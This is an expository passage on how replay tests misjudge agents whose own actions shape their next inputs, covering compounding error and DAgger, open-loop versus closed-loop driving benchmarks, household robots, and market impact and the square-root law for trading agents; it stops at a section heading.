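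## When an agent's own mistakes become its next inputs

An agent's actions can change its next inputs even if nobody else reacts to them. Suppose a self-driving car on an empty road steers slightly too far left. Its next camera image shows the road from 20 centimeters left of where a good driver would be, and the car has to steer from there. In a replay test, the next image comes from the recording, so it shows the road from the middle of the lane despite the error. Language-model agents that use tools face the same difficulty. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that each result enters the agent's history and affects every later decision.

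### Why errors can grow with the square of time

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analyzed this problem for *imitation learning*, in which a program learns to copy an expert from recordings. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the program's action differs from the expert's in a recorded state, and let $T$ be the number of steps in a run. A replay test then expects $T\varepsilon$ errors. If each step costs at most 1, the program's total cost after release, $J(\pi)$, can exceed the expert's cost, $J(\pi^*)$, by much more than that:

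$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the chance of leaving the expert's course, which is at most $T\varepsilon$ over $T$ steps. The other comes from the mistakes that may follow. Off course, the program faces situations that the recordings don't cover, and it may get every remaining step wrong, at a cost of up to $T$. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that the bound is tight, so in some problems the extra cost does grow with $T^2$.

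In the extreme case, an agent has an error rate of 1% on recorded states, a run lasts 100 steps, and after the first error every later action is wrong too. The replay test puts the agent back on course after each error, so it expects 1 error. After release, action number $t$ is right only if all actions up to then were right, which has probability $0.99^t$. The expected number of errors is therefore

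$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} (1 - 0.99^t) \approx 37$$

Of the 1,000 runs behind this average, 366 have no errors and the other 634 have 59 on average. In short runs, errors grow roughly with the square of time. Going from 10 steps to 20 doubles the replay test's forecast from 0.1 errors to 0.2, but the true number almost quadruples, from 0.53 to 1.97.

Few real agents are so helpless after one mistake. Suppose that after each error the agent has some fixed chance of getting its next action right and being back on course:

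| Chance of recovery per step | Errors in 100 steps | Errors in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 114.3 |
| 10% | 8.4 | 17.4 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Replay test's forecast | 1 | 2 |

If the agent has a 50% chance of recovering at each step, a lapse lasts two steps on average, so the agent makes about twice as many errors as the replay test predicts. The number of errors also goes back to growing roughly in proportion to the length of the run.

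Ross, Gordon and Bagnell prove a general version of this. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is small. If the mistake is beyond repair, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the formula again grows with $T^2$. But $\varepsilon$ here is the error rate in the states that the agent itself reaches, which a replay test doesn't measure. Even where mistakes are easy to repair, an agent that doesn't know how to recover benefits little.

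### What DAgger changed

Recordings of good drivers contain few examples of recovery, because good drivers seldom need to recover. In the same paper, Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"):

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on everything so far, and repeat.

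The training data thus come to include the policy's own mistakes and ways to recover from them. If some policy can copy the expert well on all the collected states, and the expert can recover from mistakes, the performance gap between the expert and the best policy found this way grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$. The number of rounds needed also grows roughly with $T$.

One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off. A program trained only on an expert's laps didn't improve with more of them, because the laps were much alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., the program trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from a distance and the recordings never showed how to get past an obstacle at close range.

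The benefit was smaller in a handwriting task, where the program read words letter by letter and used its last guess as a clue to the next letter. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. The program's last guess was only a small part of its next input, so a mistake had less effect on the next guess.

DAgger doesn't help when an agent's mistakes can't be undone. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, asking the expert during training gives no advantage over simply copying the expert's demonstrations.

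### What happened in driving tests

Driving researchers call a test "closed-loop" if the car's own moves determine what it sees next, even if all other cars follow a script. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, compared such a test with replay. They trained a varied set of networks to steer through CARLA, a simulated town with traffic, and measured how well each network predicted an expert's steering and how well it drove. Prediction accuracy was only weakly correlated with driving performance, and networks with the same prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove.

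One reason is that an average error ignores direction. A car that moves 1 centimeter too far left at each of 100 steps ends up a meter off course. If the same errors go left and right at random, it typically ends up about 10 centimeters off. Codevilla and colleagues found ways to score recordings that tracked driving quality better than the usual squared error did, some by over 60%. Adding images from cameras turned to the side also helped, probably because they resemble the view from a car that has gone off course.

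Replay looked even worse in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023), which tested planners on 1,118 scenes in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic. The open-loop score measures how well a planner predicts the human driver's path over the next eight seconds. The closed-loop score rates 15 seconds of the planner's own driving, among cars that react to it, on collisions, progress and comfort.

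| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 42 | 92 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rule-based) | 38 | 77 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.77, so choosing by the replay score would have been worse than choosing at random. PDM-Open, which scored best in replay, receives no information about other cars. In one closed-loop scene, it extrapolated its own small errors until it left the road.

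But compounding error is only part of the explanation. The researchers also built a hybrid that follows PDM-Closed's path for two seconds and then adds learned corrections. Since nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds, the hybrid drives as well as PDM-Closed, with a closed-loop score of 92. Its open-loop score, however, is 84, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed. Much of the open-loop score therefore depended on predictions that had no effect on the driving. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* adds that open-loop metrics often penalize valid alternatives, such as choosing a different lane from the human driver.

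The closed-loop scores may be biased too. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a paper on the nuPlan benchmark, warns that they may favor a planner built on the Intelligent Driver Model, because the simulated traffic uses a version of the same model. This bias can't explain much of the reversal, since that planner still scored 76 when the other cars replayed their recorded paths.

Newer replay tests check whether the planned path is safe, rather than whether it matches the human's. *NAVSIM* (2024) moves the car along its planned path for four seconds while the other cars follow their recorded paths, and checks whether the car collides, leaves the road or makes too little progress. The planner gets no new input during that time. These scores agreed better with closed-loop results than nuPlan's open-loop score did. Shortening the closed-loop runs from 15 seconds to 4, which leaves less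 time for errors to compound, improved the agreement further. Making the other cars react had little effect. In this comparison, the planner's own accumulated errors seem to have mattered more than other drivers' reactions.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a test of recovery without running a full simulation. Before testing any planner, they rendered camera images from positions around the point a human driver reached after four seconds, up to 2 meters to either side. The planner plans first from the real image, then from each rendered one. Positions closer to where the first plan would have taken the car count more toward the score. Across 83 planners, these scores had a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop scores, compared with 0.83 for the best single-stage test. But the closed-loop runs lasted only eight seconds and gave planners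 perfect knowledge of their surroundings.

Longer routes leave more room for small faults to grow. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.90 across eight planners. For the older measure, distance from the human's path, the correlation with Bench2Drive was −0.36 across seven planners. A negative correlation is expected because a smaller distance is better, but one this weak could easily be chance. The largest reversal was SafeDrive, which had the best collision score on NAVSIM but fell from third place overall to fifth on Bench2Drive. It drives cautiously, and Bench2Drive penalizes slowness. The researchers suggest a "snowball effect", in which a car that is slightly slow loses little in four seconds,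 but over a whole route may miss a green light, wait through the red and eventually run out of time.

The most recent comparison is less reassuring. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six driving models on NAVSIM and AlpaSim. AlpaSim reconstructs real scenes and renders them from wherever the tested car goes, while other cars replay their recorded paths. DrivoR had the highest NAVSIM score, 93.7, but scored only 0.349 out of 1 on AlpaSim. The paper's own model, also called Lao Siji, scored 88.5 on NAVSIM and 0.907 on AlpaSim. The comparison favors Lao Siji, because only it and the runner-up had trained in AlpaSim. But DrivoR also came no better than third on two other closed-loop benchmarks, in which none of the six had trained.

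Much of Lao Siji's lead comes from a method derived from DAgger. Lao Siji's developers let the model drive, used a teacher program with access to the map to compute paths back to the lane from the states the model reached, and trained the model on those corrections. Without the corrections, the AlpaSim score fell by 0.117. No other car reacted in any of these runs, so the improvement came from better handling of the consequences of the model's own steering.

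### A household robot that acts unasked

A robot that helps at home without being asked may change what people decide to do. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind scoring such a robot on recorded behavior, that the robot will meet the same states as in the recordings and that the person's goals will stay the same.

To see what happens without fixed states, they model a robot whose every error makes further errors more likely. If it starts with an error rate of $\varepsilon_0$ and each error adds $k$, it gets every action wrong after $(1 - \varepsilon_0)/k$ errors. With a starting rate of 10% and an increase of 5 percentage points per error, that takes 18 errors, or about 51 steps on average. Their theorem guarantees a 95% probability of reaching that point by step 436. But the model leaves out recovery, so the robot is certain to reach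 it eventually, and the theorem only bounds how long that takes.

Their experiment is better evidence. They tested two existing methods for predicting which objects a person will need, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, in three simulated households with two kinds of simulated user. One followed a script, skipping tasks the robot had already done and fetching misplaced objects from wherever the robot had left them. The other was a language model that could accept, undo or redirect what the robot did. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, is higher when a robot does more of the needed tasks and fewer unneeded ones.

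| Method | Recorded behavior | Scripted user | Language-model user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.264 | 0.216 |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.296 | 0.002 |

Most of SLaTe-PRO's loss already occurred with the scripted user, who never changed plans in response to the robot. With the language-model user, STREAK added a net 160% to the work the user would have done alone. The size of these drops is uncertain, because the closed-loop score counts actions the user had to undo or correct, which don't exist in a recording. The methods also retrained every five days on data that included the robot's mistakes. Leaving out the actions that users rejected made performance worse. Patel and Chernova suspect that this moved the training data further from the situations the robot met, which is the problem DAgger addresses.

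Without fixed goals, the difficulty is of another kind. In their example, a busy person always has scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns for breakfast. Once the robot makes the toast and hash browns, the person has time to cook an omelet with vegetables instead. A robot optimized for the recorded breakfasts won't have the vegetables ready. Let $H(\pi)$ be the goals a person adopts when living with policy $\pi$, and $V(\pi, g)$ the value that person and robot produce together under goals $g$. If $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the best policy for the recorded goals, then

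$$\max_{\pi} V(\pi, H(\pi)) \ge V(\pi_{\text{off}}, H(\pi_{\text{off}}))$$

The inequality is almost trivial, since $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is one of the policies on the left. It becomes strict when the person adopts goals that $\pi_{\text{off}}$ serves badly. The derivation assumes that people choose the goals that produce the most value. Because they could always keep their old goals, new ones can only make the robot's help worth more. A replay test may therefore underrate a robot because it uses the recorded goals, and still select the wrong robot. If goals don't change, the policy that is best for the recorded goals is also best after release, provided that its evaluation covers the states it reaches.

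The experiment doesn't test any of this, because its simulated people kept their recorded goals, apart from occasionally starting on one early. The argument about changing goals is therefore supported only by the derivation.

### How close is close enough

Developers often change an agent a little at a time. In principle, the old version's recordings should be good enough for testing the new version, but only if the two act so much alike that they meet much the same situations.

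If both versions run from the same starting point with the same random events, they stay in identical states until the first action on which they differ. If they differ in a share $\beta$ of the old version's states, the chance that they separate within $T$ steps is at most $T\beta$. For 100 steps and $\beta = 1\%$, this limit is 100%, so it rules nothing out. If differences are equally likely at every step, 63% of runs separate. About 10% separate at $\beta = 0.1\%$, and 1% at $\beta = 0.01\%$. Ross and colleagues find the same threshold in their analysis of DAgger, where a bound on how far two policies' states differ is informative only if $\beta$ is below $1/T$.

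So for an agent with distinct actions, "close" means that $\beta$ is far below $1/T$. For a run of 100 steps, agreement on 99% of actions is not close enough. Developers can measure $\beta$ before release, unlike the sensitivity of a market or a user population, by running the new version on enough of the old version's recordings.

This standard is too strict for steering, because two driving policies almost never choose exactly the same angle. Small differences matter only if they don't fade. The car that moves 1 centimeter too far left at every step ends up a meter off course, but if it also corrected 10% of its current offset at each step, it would settle at 10 centimeters. A replay test that always starts from the middle of the lane gives the car the same score with or without this correction, because there is no offset to correct. To detect the difference, a tester has to start the car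 off course, as Cao and colleagues do, and the simulator has to be accurate there. According to *Argus* (2026), a paper on training driving policies, AlpaSim's reconstructions are faithful only near the recorded path, so the simulator keeps the car within 4 meters of it.

Similar weights or a shared design are weak evidence that two models will behave alike. Lao Siji started from openpilot, an existing driver-assistance model. Its final training changed the trained weights by only 3.9%, although the developers also added a small module for following a route. Yet the AlpaSim score rose from 0.377 to 0.907.

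Some evidence suggests that replay works within one family of models. Wang and colleagues' comparison of driving benchmarks cites Waymo research which found that a model's open-loop error and its closed-loop failures follow a regular curve as data and computing power increase, but only within a single architecture. Gao and colleagues found an exception among closely related versions of their own model. The version trained longest on human recordings had the lowest open-loop error of its group, but also the largest increase in runs that ended off the road or in an at-fault collision.

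## How much an order moves the price

A trading agent's inputs change because of its own errors and because other people respond to its trades. When it buys, they ask for higher prices. This *market impact* is the environment response that researchers have measured best. Exchanges record every order, so testers can use other traders' past large orders to estimate roughly how an agent's own orders would move the price before they release it.

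### Why buying raises the price

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an *order book*, a list of offers to trade at stated prices. A *limit order* names a price and can wait in the book. A *market order* trades at once against the best offers there. Suppose the book holds offers to sell 100 shares at \$10.00, 200 at \$10.01 and 300 at \$10.02. A market order to buy 400 shares takes all the shares at the first two prices and 100 at \$10.02, for an average price of \$10.01. The next buyer has to pay \$10.02. A backtest that fills the whole order at the last recorded price would charge \$10.00 for every share and leave the price unchanged.

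In real order books, the volume available at the best price is only about a thousandth of what trades in a day, according to *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (Tóth, Lempérière and colleagues, 2011). Large traders therefore split each order into many small ones and execute them over time, a sequence called a *metaorder*.

Using up offers is the *mechanical* part of impact. There may also be an *informational* part, because other traders can take a purchase as a sign that the buyer knows something and raise their own prices. Neither is the same as a good forecast. An agent that buys just before good news will see the price rise, but it would have risen anyway. To keep these apart, Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, defines impact $j_t$ as the difference between the actual return $x_t$ and the return $y_t$ that would have occurred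 if the investor hadn't traded:

$$x_t = y_t + j_t$$

For an agent that has never traded, the recorded returns are $y_t$, and a backtest leaves out $j_t$. Nobody can observe the same market with and without an order, so researchers have to compare many orders and rule out other explanations for the price changes.

Some evidence that price impact is partly informational comes from Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange where traders can publish the direction, size and duration of a large order before it starts. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (Barone and Lillo, 2026) compared 465,000 announced orders with 4.3 million large orders that traders had split up without announcing them. The announced orders moved the price about 10 basis points (0.1%) less during execution than comparable unannounced ones, and about 5 basis points (0.05%) less permanently. One explanation is that traders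 with secret information rarely announce their plans, so others have less reason to fear an announced order. Other traders also had time to prepare, and the order book tilted toward the side that would absorb the order. Traders chose which orders to announce, so the study can't show what would happen if a given order were made public.

Impact also differs in how long it lasts. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, call it *temporary* if a brief imbalance between supply and demand causes it and the price then recovers, and *permanent* if it lasts at least until the trader has finished. Other traders contribute to the recovery. According to *The short term price impact of trades is universal* (2017), they first add orders in the same direction as a trade but soon start trading the other way.

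An agent pays for temporary impact only on the shares it is trading at the time, while permanent impact changes all its later prices. Both can distort its measured performance. If an agent keeps buying and values its holdings at the latest price, it will report a gain that its own orders produced, and some of that gain may vanish when it stops buying.

### A straight line or a square root

The classic model of informational impact comes from Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*. An insider knows what an asset is worth, noise traders buy and sell at random, and market makers see only the total of everyone's orders, $y$. They set the price to their best estimate of the asset's value given that total. With a single round of trading and normally distributed values and noise, the result is

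$$p = p_0 + \lambda y, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_v}{2\sigma_u}$$

where $p_0$ is the price before trading, $\sigma_v$ is the uncertainty about the asset's value and $\sigma_u$ is the typical size of the noise traders' total order. The slope $\lambda$, known as Kyle's lambda, is the price change per share. If $\sigma_v$ is \$2 and $\sigma_u$ is 10,000 shares, $\lambda$ is \$0.0001, so buying 1,000 shares raises the price by 10 cents and buying 4,000 raises it by 40. More noise makes the insider harder to spot and so reduces the impact. The 2 in the formula appears because the insider, who knows that buying raises the price, buys only enough to close half the gap between price and value.

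Impact in this model is linear and permanent. The trader in the earlier examples, whose profit per unit fell by 0.5 with each unit bought, faced the same kind of straight line. For metaorders, measurements instead support the *square-root law*:

$$I = Y\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

Here $I$ is the average relative price change between the first and last trade of a metaorder, $Q$ is its size in shares, and $V$ is the asset's total daily trading volume in shares. The daily volatility $\sigma$ is the typical size of a day's price change, and $Y$ is a constant, commonly about 0.5. An order four times as large moves the price only twice as far, but small orders have a surprisingly large effect. As Tóth and colleagues note, if $Y$ is 1, buying a hundredth of the daily volume moves the price by a tenth of the daily volatility.

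The formula doesn't include the time taken to execute the order. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) gives the example of two orders of the same size, one executed at 0.1% of market volume and the other at 1%. The slower one takes ten times as long, but both have essentially the same impact.

The most extensive test used data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Yuki Sato and Kiyoshi Kanazawa of Kyoto University obtained records of all orders from 2012 to 2019, with identifiers that let them group each anonymous trader's orders. They counted a trader's consecutive market orders in the same direction on the same day as one metaorder, which gave about 100 million metaorders. They then estimated the exponent $\delta$ in $I \propto Q^\delta$ separately for each liquid stock and for 1,293 active traders. They had enough data to keep the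 error for each stock to about 0.1. For both stocks and traders, the exponents equaled 1/2 within statistical error. Earlier estimates, most of them from a single firm's records, had ranged from 0.4 to 0.7.

The result for individual traders matters most for testing a new agent, because other people's orders would have been a poor guide to the agent's impact if the exponent had depended on who was trading.

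A square root could also appear without any order moving the price, as Jean-Philippe Bouchaud explains in *What the Tokyo data cornucopia reveals about market impact*. Random price changes grow with the square root of time. Suppose a trader's signal predicts a fixed fraction of the price change over a period $T$, and the trader buys at a steady rate throughout. The order size is then proportional to $T$ and the price rise to $\sqrt{T}$, so the rise is proportional to the square root of the order size. Bouchaud rejects this explanation because the law held in Tokyo for informed and uninformed traders alike. His argument is strong, but he has advocated a mechanical explanation for 15 years, and the data come from trades that people chose to make.

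Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested the law on 178 days of trading in Apple shares. The data didn't identify traders, so Vasaikar had to reconstruct the metaorders from anonymous orders. A square root fitted better than a straight line or a logarithm. Correcting for bias lowered the estimate of $Y$ from 0.69 to 0.34, so the level of impact was much less certain than its shape. The shape isn't entirely settled either. *Beyond the square root* (2014) argues that impact depends logarithmically on both the order's size and its share of market volume during execution, which would mean that trading speed does affect impact.

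### Why a square root?

A good explanation of the law would help to predict where it stops working. Tóth and colleagues base theirs on a *latent order book*, which contains all the trades people would be willing to make, including those they haven't yet placed. Few offers remain near the current price because its constant movement has already used them up. Farther away, the number of shares on offer grows in proportion to the distance $u$ from the current price, as $bu$. To buy $Q$ shares, a trader must therefore raise the price by $\Delta$, where

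$$Q = \int_0^{\Delta} bu\,du = \frac{b\Delta^2}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = \sqrt{\frac{2Q}{b}}$$

Each further rise in the price brings out more sellers than the last. But according to Bouchaud's column, the model predicts that impact will be linear for small orders and will start to follow the square-root law only at sizes 100 to 1,000 times larger than in the Tokyo data, where the law seems to hold even for single transactions. Bouchaud, who helped develop the model, thinks its mathematics may need a complete overhaul, or the whole approach may be wrong.

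Bonart derives the law from the fact that price changes are nearly unpredictable. If they are unpredictable both with and without a given trader, and the trader has no special information, then the trader's successive impacts must be uncorrelated. Their variances therefore add, so the variance of the total impact after $n$ trades is proportional to $n$, and its typical size is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$.

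Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth object that this describes the spread of the impact, whereas the law is about its average. Someone who takes 100 steps left or right at random typically ends up about 10 steps from the starting point, but their average position is the starting point. They argue that deriving the average from the spread requires the market to recognize when a metaorder began, which is very hard with anonymous orders. They also describe a market in which prices are unpredictable but a single metaorder's impact is roughly proportional to $Q^{3/4}$.

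Bonart applies the argument to a trader's continuing strategy rather than to a single order. Traders who compete to exploit predictable prices can, he says, produce the effect without identifying who is trading. On one reading, this implies that an order placed long after the trader's previous one shouldn't follow the law. Bouchaud and his coauthors say this prediction doesn't seem to fit their firm's data, which they are re-examining.

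Another theory, by Farmer, Gerig, Lillo and Waelbroeck, assumes that the average price a trader pays equals the price that remains after the order, so those who sell to the trader break even. It predicts that the exponent depends on the distribution of metaorder lengths. Sato and Kanazawa's data contradicted this prediction.

Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth favor an argument from trading volume. In its simplest form, $M$ metaorders of equal size make up a day's volume, each with impact $Y\sigma M^{-\delta}$. If their directions are independent, their squared impacts add up to

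$$M\,(Y\sigma M^{-\delta})^2 = Y^2\sigma^2 M^{1-2\delta}$$

With $\delta = 1/2$, metaorders account for the same share of the day's variance whether there are ten of them or a thousand. The share depends on their number for any other exponent, unless $Y$ changes to compensate. But the three researchers don't know why the share should be constant. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) likewise finds no consensus on the origin of the law. The competing theories are all designed to reproduce the same measurements, so they offer little guidance on what happens beyond them.

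### How impact limits a strategy

The law can correct a backtest even though there is no agreed explanation for it. Suppose an agent's signal predicts that a stock will rise by 0.20%, apart from the effect of the agent's own orders. The stock's daily volatility is 2% and $Y$ is 0.5, so $Y\sigma$ is 1%. Buying 1% of the daily volume then moves the price by $1\% \times \sqrt{0.01} = 0.10\%$ on average, and buying 4% moves it by 0.20%.

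The agent doesn't pay the full increase on every share, since it buys the early ones before the price has risen much. If the increase during the order also grows with the square root of the number of shares bought so far, the average extra cost per share is two thirds of the final increase, because $\int_0^1 \sqrt{x}\,dx = 2/3$. In the following table, \$100 million of the stock trades per day, and the agent can sell again at no cost once its impact has faded.

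| Order as share of daily volume | Final price impact | Average cost | Actual profit | Profit in backtest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.067% | \$1,333 | \$2,000 |
| 4% | 0.20% | 0.133% | \$2,667 | \$8,000 |
| 6.25% | 0.25% | 0.167% | \$2,083 | \$12,500 |
| 9% | 0.30% | 0.200% | \$0 | \$18,000 |

With impact included, total profit is highest when the order is 4% of daily volume. An order that size raises the price by 0.20%, which is as much as the signal is worth, so buying more would reduce total profit. At 9%, impact cancels the entire gain. A backtest without impact shows a return of 0.20% at every size, so its total profit keeps growing with the order.

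The best size is proportional to $1/Y^2$, so it is very sensitive to $Y$. With Vasaikar's two estimates for Apple, 0.69 and 0.34, it would be 2.1% or 8.7% of daily volume. An agent that bought 4% of daily volume would earn about \$640 under the first estimate and \$4,370 under the second. So an adjusted backtest can show that impact limits the strategy, but its estimate of the limit may be far off.

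The wrong impact formula can make an agent lose money on a profitable signal. Suppose the developers assume linear impact and fit the line to orders of 4% of daily volume, which move the price by 0.20%. For a weak signal worth 0.05%, the agent would then buy 1% of daily volume, expecting an average cost of 0.025%. The true average cost at that size, under the square-root law, is 0.067%, so the agent loses money. The best order would be only a quarter as large. Bouchaud's column also describes the opposite mistake, in which a trader assumes a square root when impact is really linear and trades too much on strong signals.

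### Trading off impact against risk

Almgren and Chriss ask how quickly a trader should execute an order of a given size. In their model, fast trading causes more temporary impact, while slow trading leaves the trader exposed to price changes for longer. For a trader who sells $n_k$ shares in period $k$ and has $x_k$ left afterwards, the expected cost $E$ and its variance are

$$E = \eta\sum_k n_k^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var} = s^2\sum_k x_k^2$$

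where $\eta$ is the temporary impact per share sold in a period and $s$ is the volatility of the price over one period. These formulas leave out permanent impact and the spread between buying and selling prices. The trader minimizes $E$ plus a constant times the variance, and chooses a larger constant the more risk matters.

Suppose a trader has four hours to sell 100 shares, $\eta$ is \$0.01 and $s$ is \$0.50. Selling everything in the first hour costs \$100 and carries no further risk in this model. Selling 25 shares an hour is the cheapest schedule, with an expected cost of \$25, but the standard deviation of that cost is about \$47. Selling 40, 30, 20 and then 10 shares raises the expected cost to \$30 and lowers the standard deviation to about \$34, so \$5 more in expected cost removes more than a quarter of the risk. Almgren and Chriss call the schedules with the lowest expected cost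 for each level of risk the *efficient frontier*.

Because price changes in the model are independent, the trader can set the whole schedule before starting. Almgren and Chriss acknowledge that an unexpected event can make the schedule wrong.

Trading slowly also saves more under the model than under the square-root law. In the example, spreading the sale over four hours cuts the expected cost by three quarters. Under the square-root law, execution time has almost no effect on cost as long as the order remains a small part of market volume. An agent trained in a simulator with the linear cost would learn to trade slowly, but might gain little from this in a real market.

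### When other costs matter more

For a small account, impact may be one of the least important things a backtest leaves out. In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, Xue (2026) ran 12 trading policies on the same synthetic prices under six sets of assumptions about how orders fill. Five policies used signals from language models, and seven were classical rules such as buy-and-hold. In the near-ideal setting, every order filled immediately and completely. The default setting added a delay of one period, incomplete fills, impact, and a charge equal to a tenth of the period's price range. Of the other four settings, one widened the gap between buying and selling prices, one lengthened the delay, one limited each order to a smaller share of volume, and one made all three changes and also raised impact.

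Xue ranked the policies by Sharpe ratio, which is average return divided by its volatility, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement between the near-ideal and default settings was 0.21 in volatile markets (95% interval 0.00 to 0.52) and 0.82 in calm ones (0.48 to 0.94). The intervals are wide and overlap, so the evidence that rankings are less stable in volatile markets is weak. In those markets, the top five policies were all classical rules under near-ideal execution, but four of the top five used language models under the default setting.

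Market impact can't explain the reordering. Each account held \$100,000, so a position was at most about 350 shares of an asset that traded around a million shares per period. The study's linear formula gives an impact of about half a basis point for an order of that size. The square-root law gives about 2 basis points if volatility is 2% per period, which is still small compared with the 20 basis points that the default setting charges when the price range is 2%. The reordering must have come mainly from delays, incomplete fills and costs per trade, whose effect on a policy depends on how often and how much it trades.

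A larger account did not change the result either. Xue reran the classical policies with \$30 million, enough for many orders to reach the limit on their share of volume. In volatile markets, agreement between the near-ideal and default rankings was 0.81 at both account sizes.

The low 0.21 comes from an unusually unstable comparison, with two assets and only 12 decisions per run. When Xue ranked the policies by total return instead of Sharpe ratio, agreement in volatile markets was 0.70. In another Sharpe ratio comparison, which covered 11 of the policies, agreement rose from 0.24 with two assets to 0.85 with ten.

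Xue also tested, on a smaller group of policies, whether the policies' own responses mattered. Agreement was 0.56 when Xue replayed the decisions from the near-ideal runs under default execution, and 0.44 when the policies could decide again after seeing how their orders had filled. Agreement may have been lower because different fills led to different later decisions, but the language model's random variation could also explain the difference.

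### Where the forecast holds

The square-root law can forecast the average cost of orders similar in size to those that traders have already placed, up to about 10% of daily volume. Developers can subtract this cost from backtest or paper-trading results. A simulated market might produce the same cost through the behavior of its traders, but only if its developers have modeled those traders well enough.

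The forecast is poor for a single order. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth cite a measurement in which the average impact is about a third of the random variation around it. At that ratio, if an order raises the price by 0.20% on average, the random changes around that average would be about 0.60%. If these changes follow a normal distribution, the price would fall during 37% of such purchases. Measuring the average impact with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 900 independent orders of this kind.

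Even the average impact is hard to forecast in a crisis, because the formula uses the volatility and volume of the day on which the order trades, and nobody knows these in advance. Suppose the agent in the capacity example plans to buy 4% of daily volume, but volatility triples to 6% and volume halves. Its order is now 8% of the volume, and the expected impact is 0.85% instead of 0.20%. This assumes that the law still holds. The Tokyo survey provides no evidence that it does, because Sato and Kanazawa excluded days on which a stock hit its daily price limit or triggered a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading after sudden price changes.

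Extrapolating to larger orders is also risky. The same formula predicts an impact of 0.50% for an order of 25% of daily volume, but an order that large is well outside the range where the evidence is good. Small daily orders can also add up to an untested size. Bonart estimates that an investor who trades 1% to 2% of a stock's volume every day for three months might move its price by about a day's volatility, and expects the law to break down around that point as other forces push the price back. The law also describes one trader's metaorder, so it can't simply be applied to each of many agents that buy the same stock at once.

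## Simulated markets that react to orders

The square-root law gives the average cost of one order, but it doesn't give the prices and offers an agent will find after trading, which an agent that trades all day needs for its next decision. Developers therefore build simulated markets in which a model of the other traders responds to the agent's orders. Such a market can replace the real one in testing only if it responds to orders in about the way the real market would, which is much harder to check than whether its prices look real.

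### Looking real and reacting realistically

*Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (Coletta, Jerome and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of realism in market simulators. A simulator has *realism in isolation* if its output looks like market data when no outside agent trades, and *interactive realism* if it also reacts realistically when one does. A recording of real market data has perfect realism in isolation but no interactive realism, because it can't react to orders. A developer who judges simulators only by their resemblance to market data will therefore always prefer a recording to a simulator that reacts.

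This fault is easy to miss because the price in a replay can still move when the agent trades. If the agent's order goes through a working order book, a large purchase uses up the cheapest offers and the price jumps. But the recorded orders that follow came from traders who never saw the purchase, and those orders bring the price back down. In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019), Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues replayed an hour of real orders and added a purchase twice the size of the best offer. Over 100 runs, the average price spiked and then moved back toward its recorded path. They also placed a large purchase in a simulated market of 100 simple trading agents, where the price settled at a new level. They didn't conclude that either method was better, because they had no real market response to compare with.

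Replay may be good enough for an agent with tiny orders. *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) points out that replay is exactly right if the agent places no orders, and should be roughly right if its orders hardly affect what others do. Replay is also still used to train agents whose whole task is to execute orders, as in *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026), which acknowledges that its replay leaves out how other participants adjust their quotes.

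### Four ways to build a reaction

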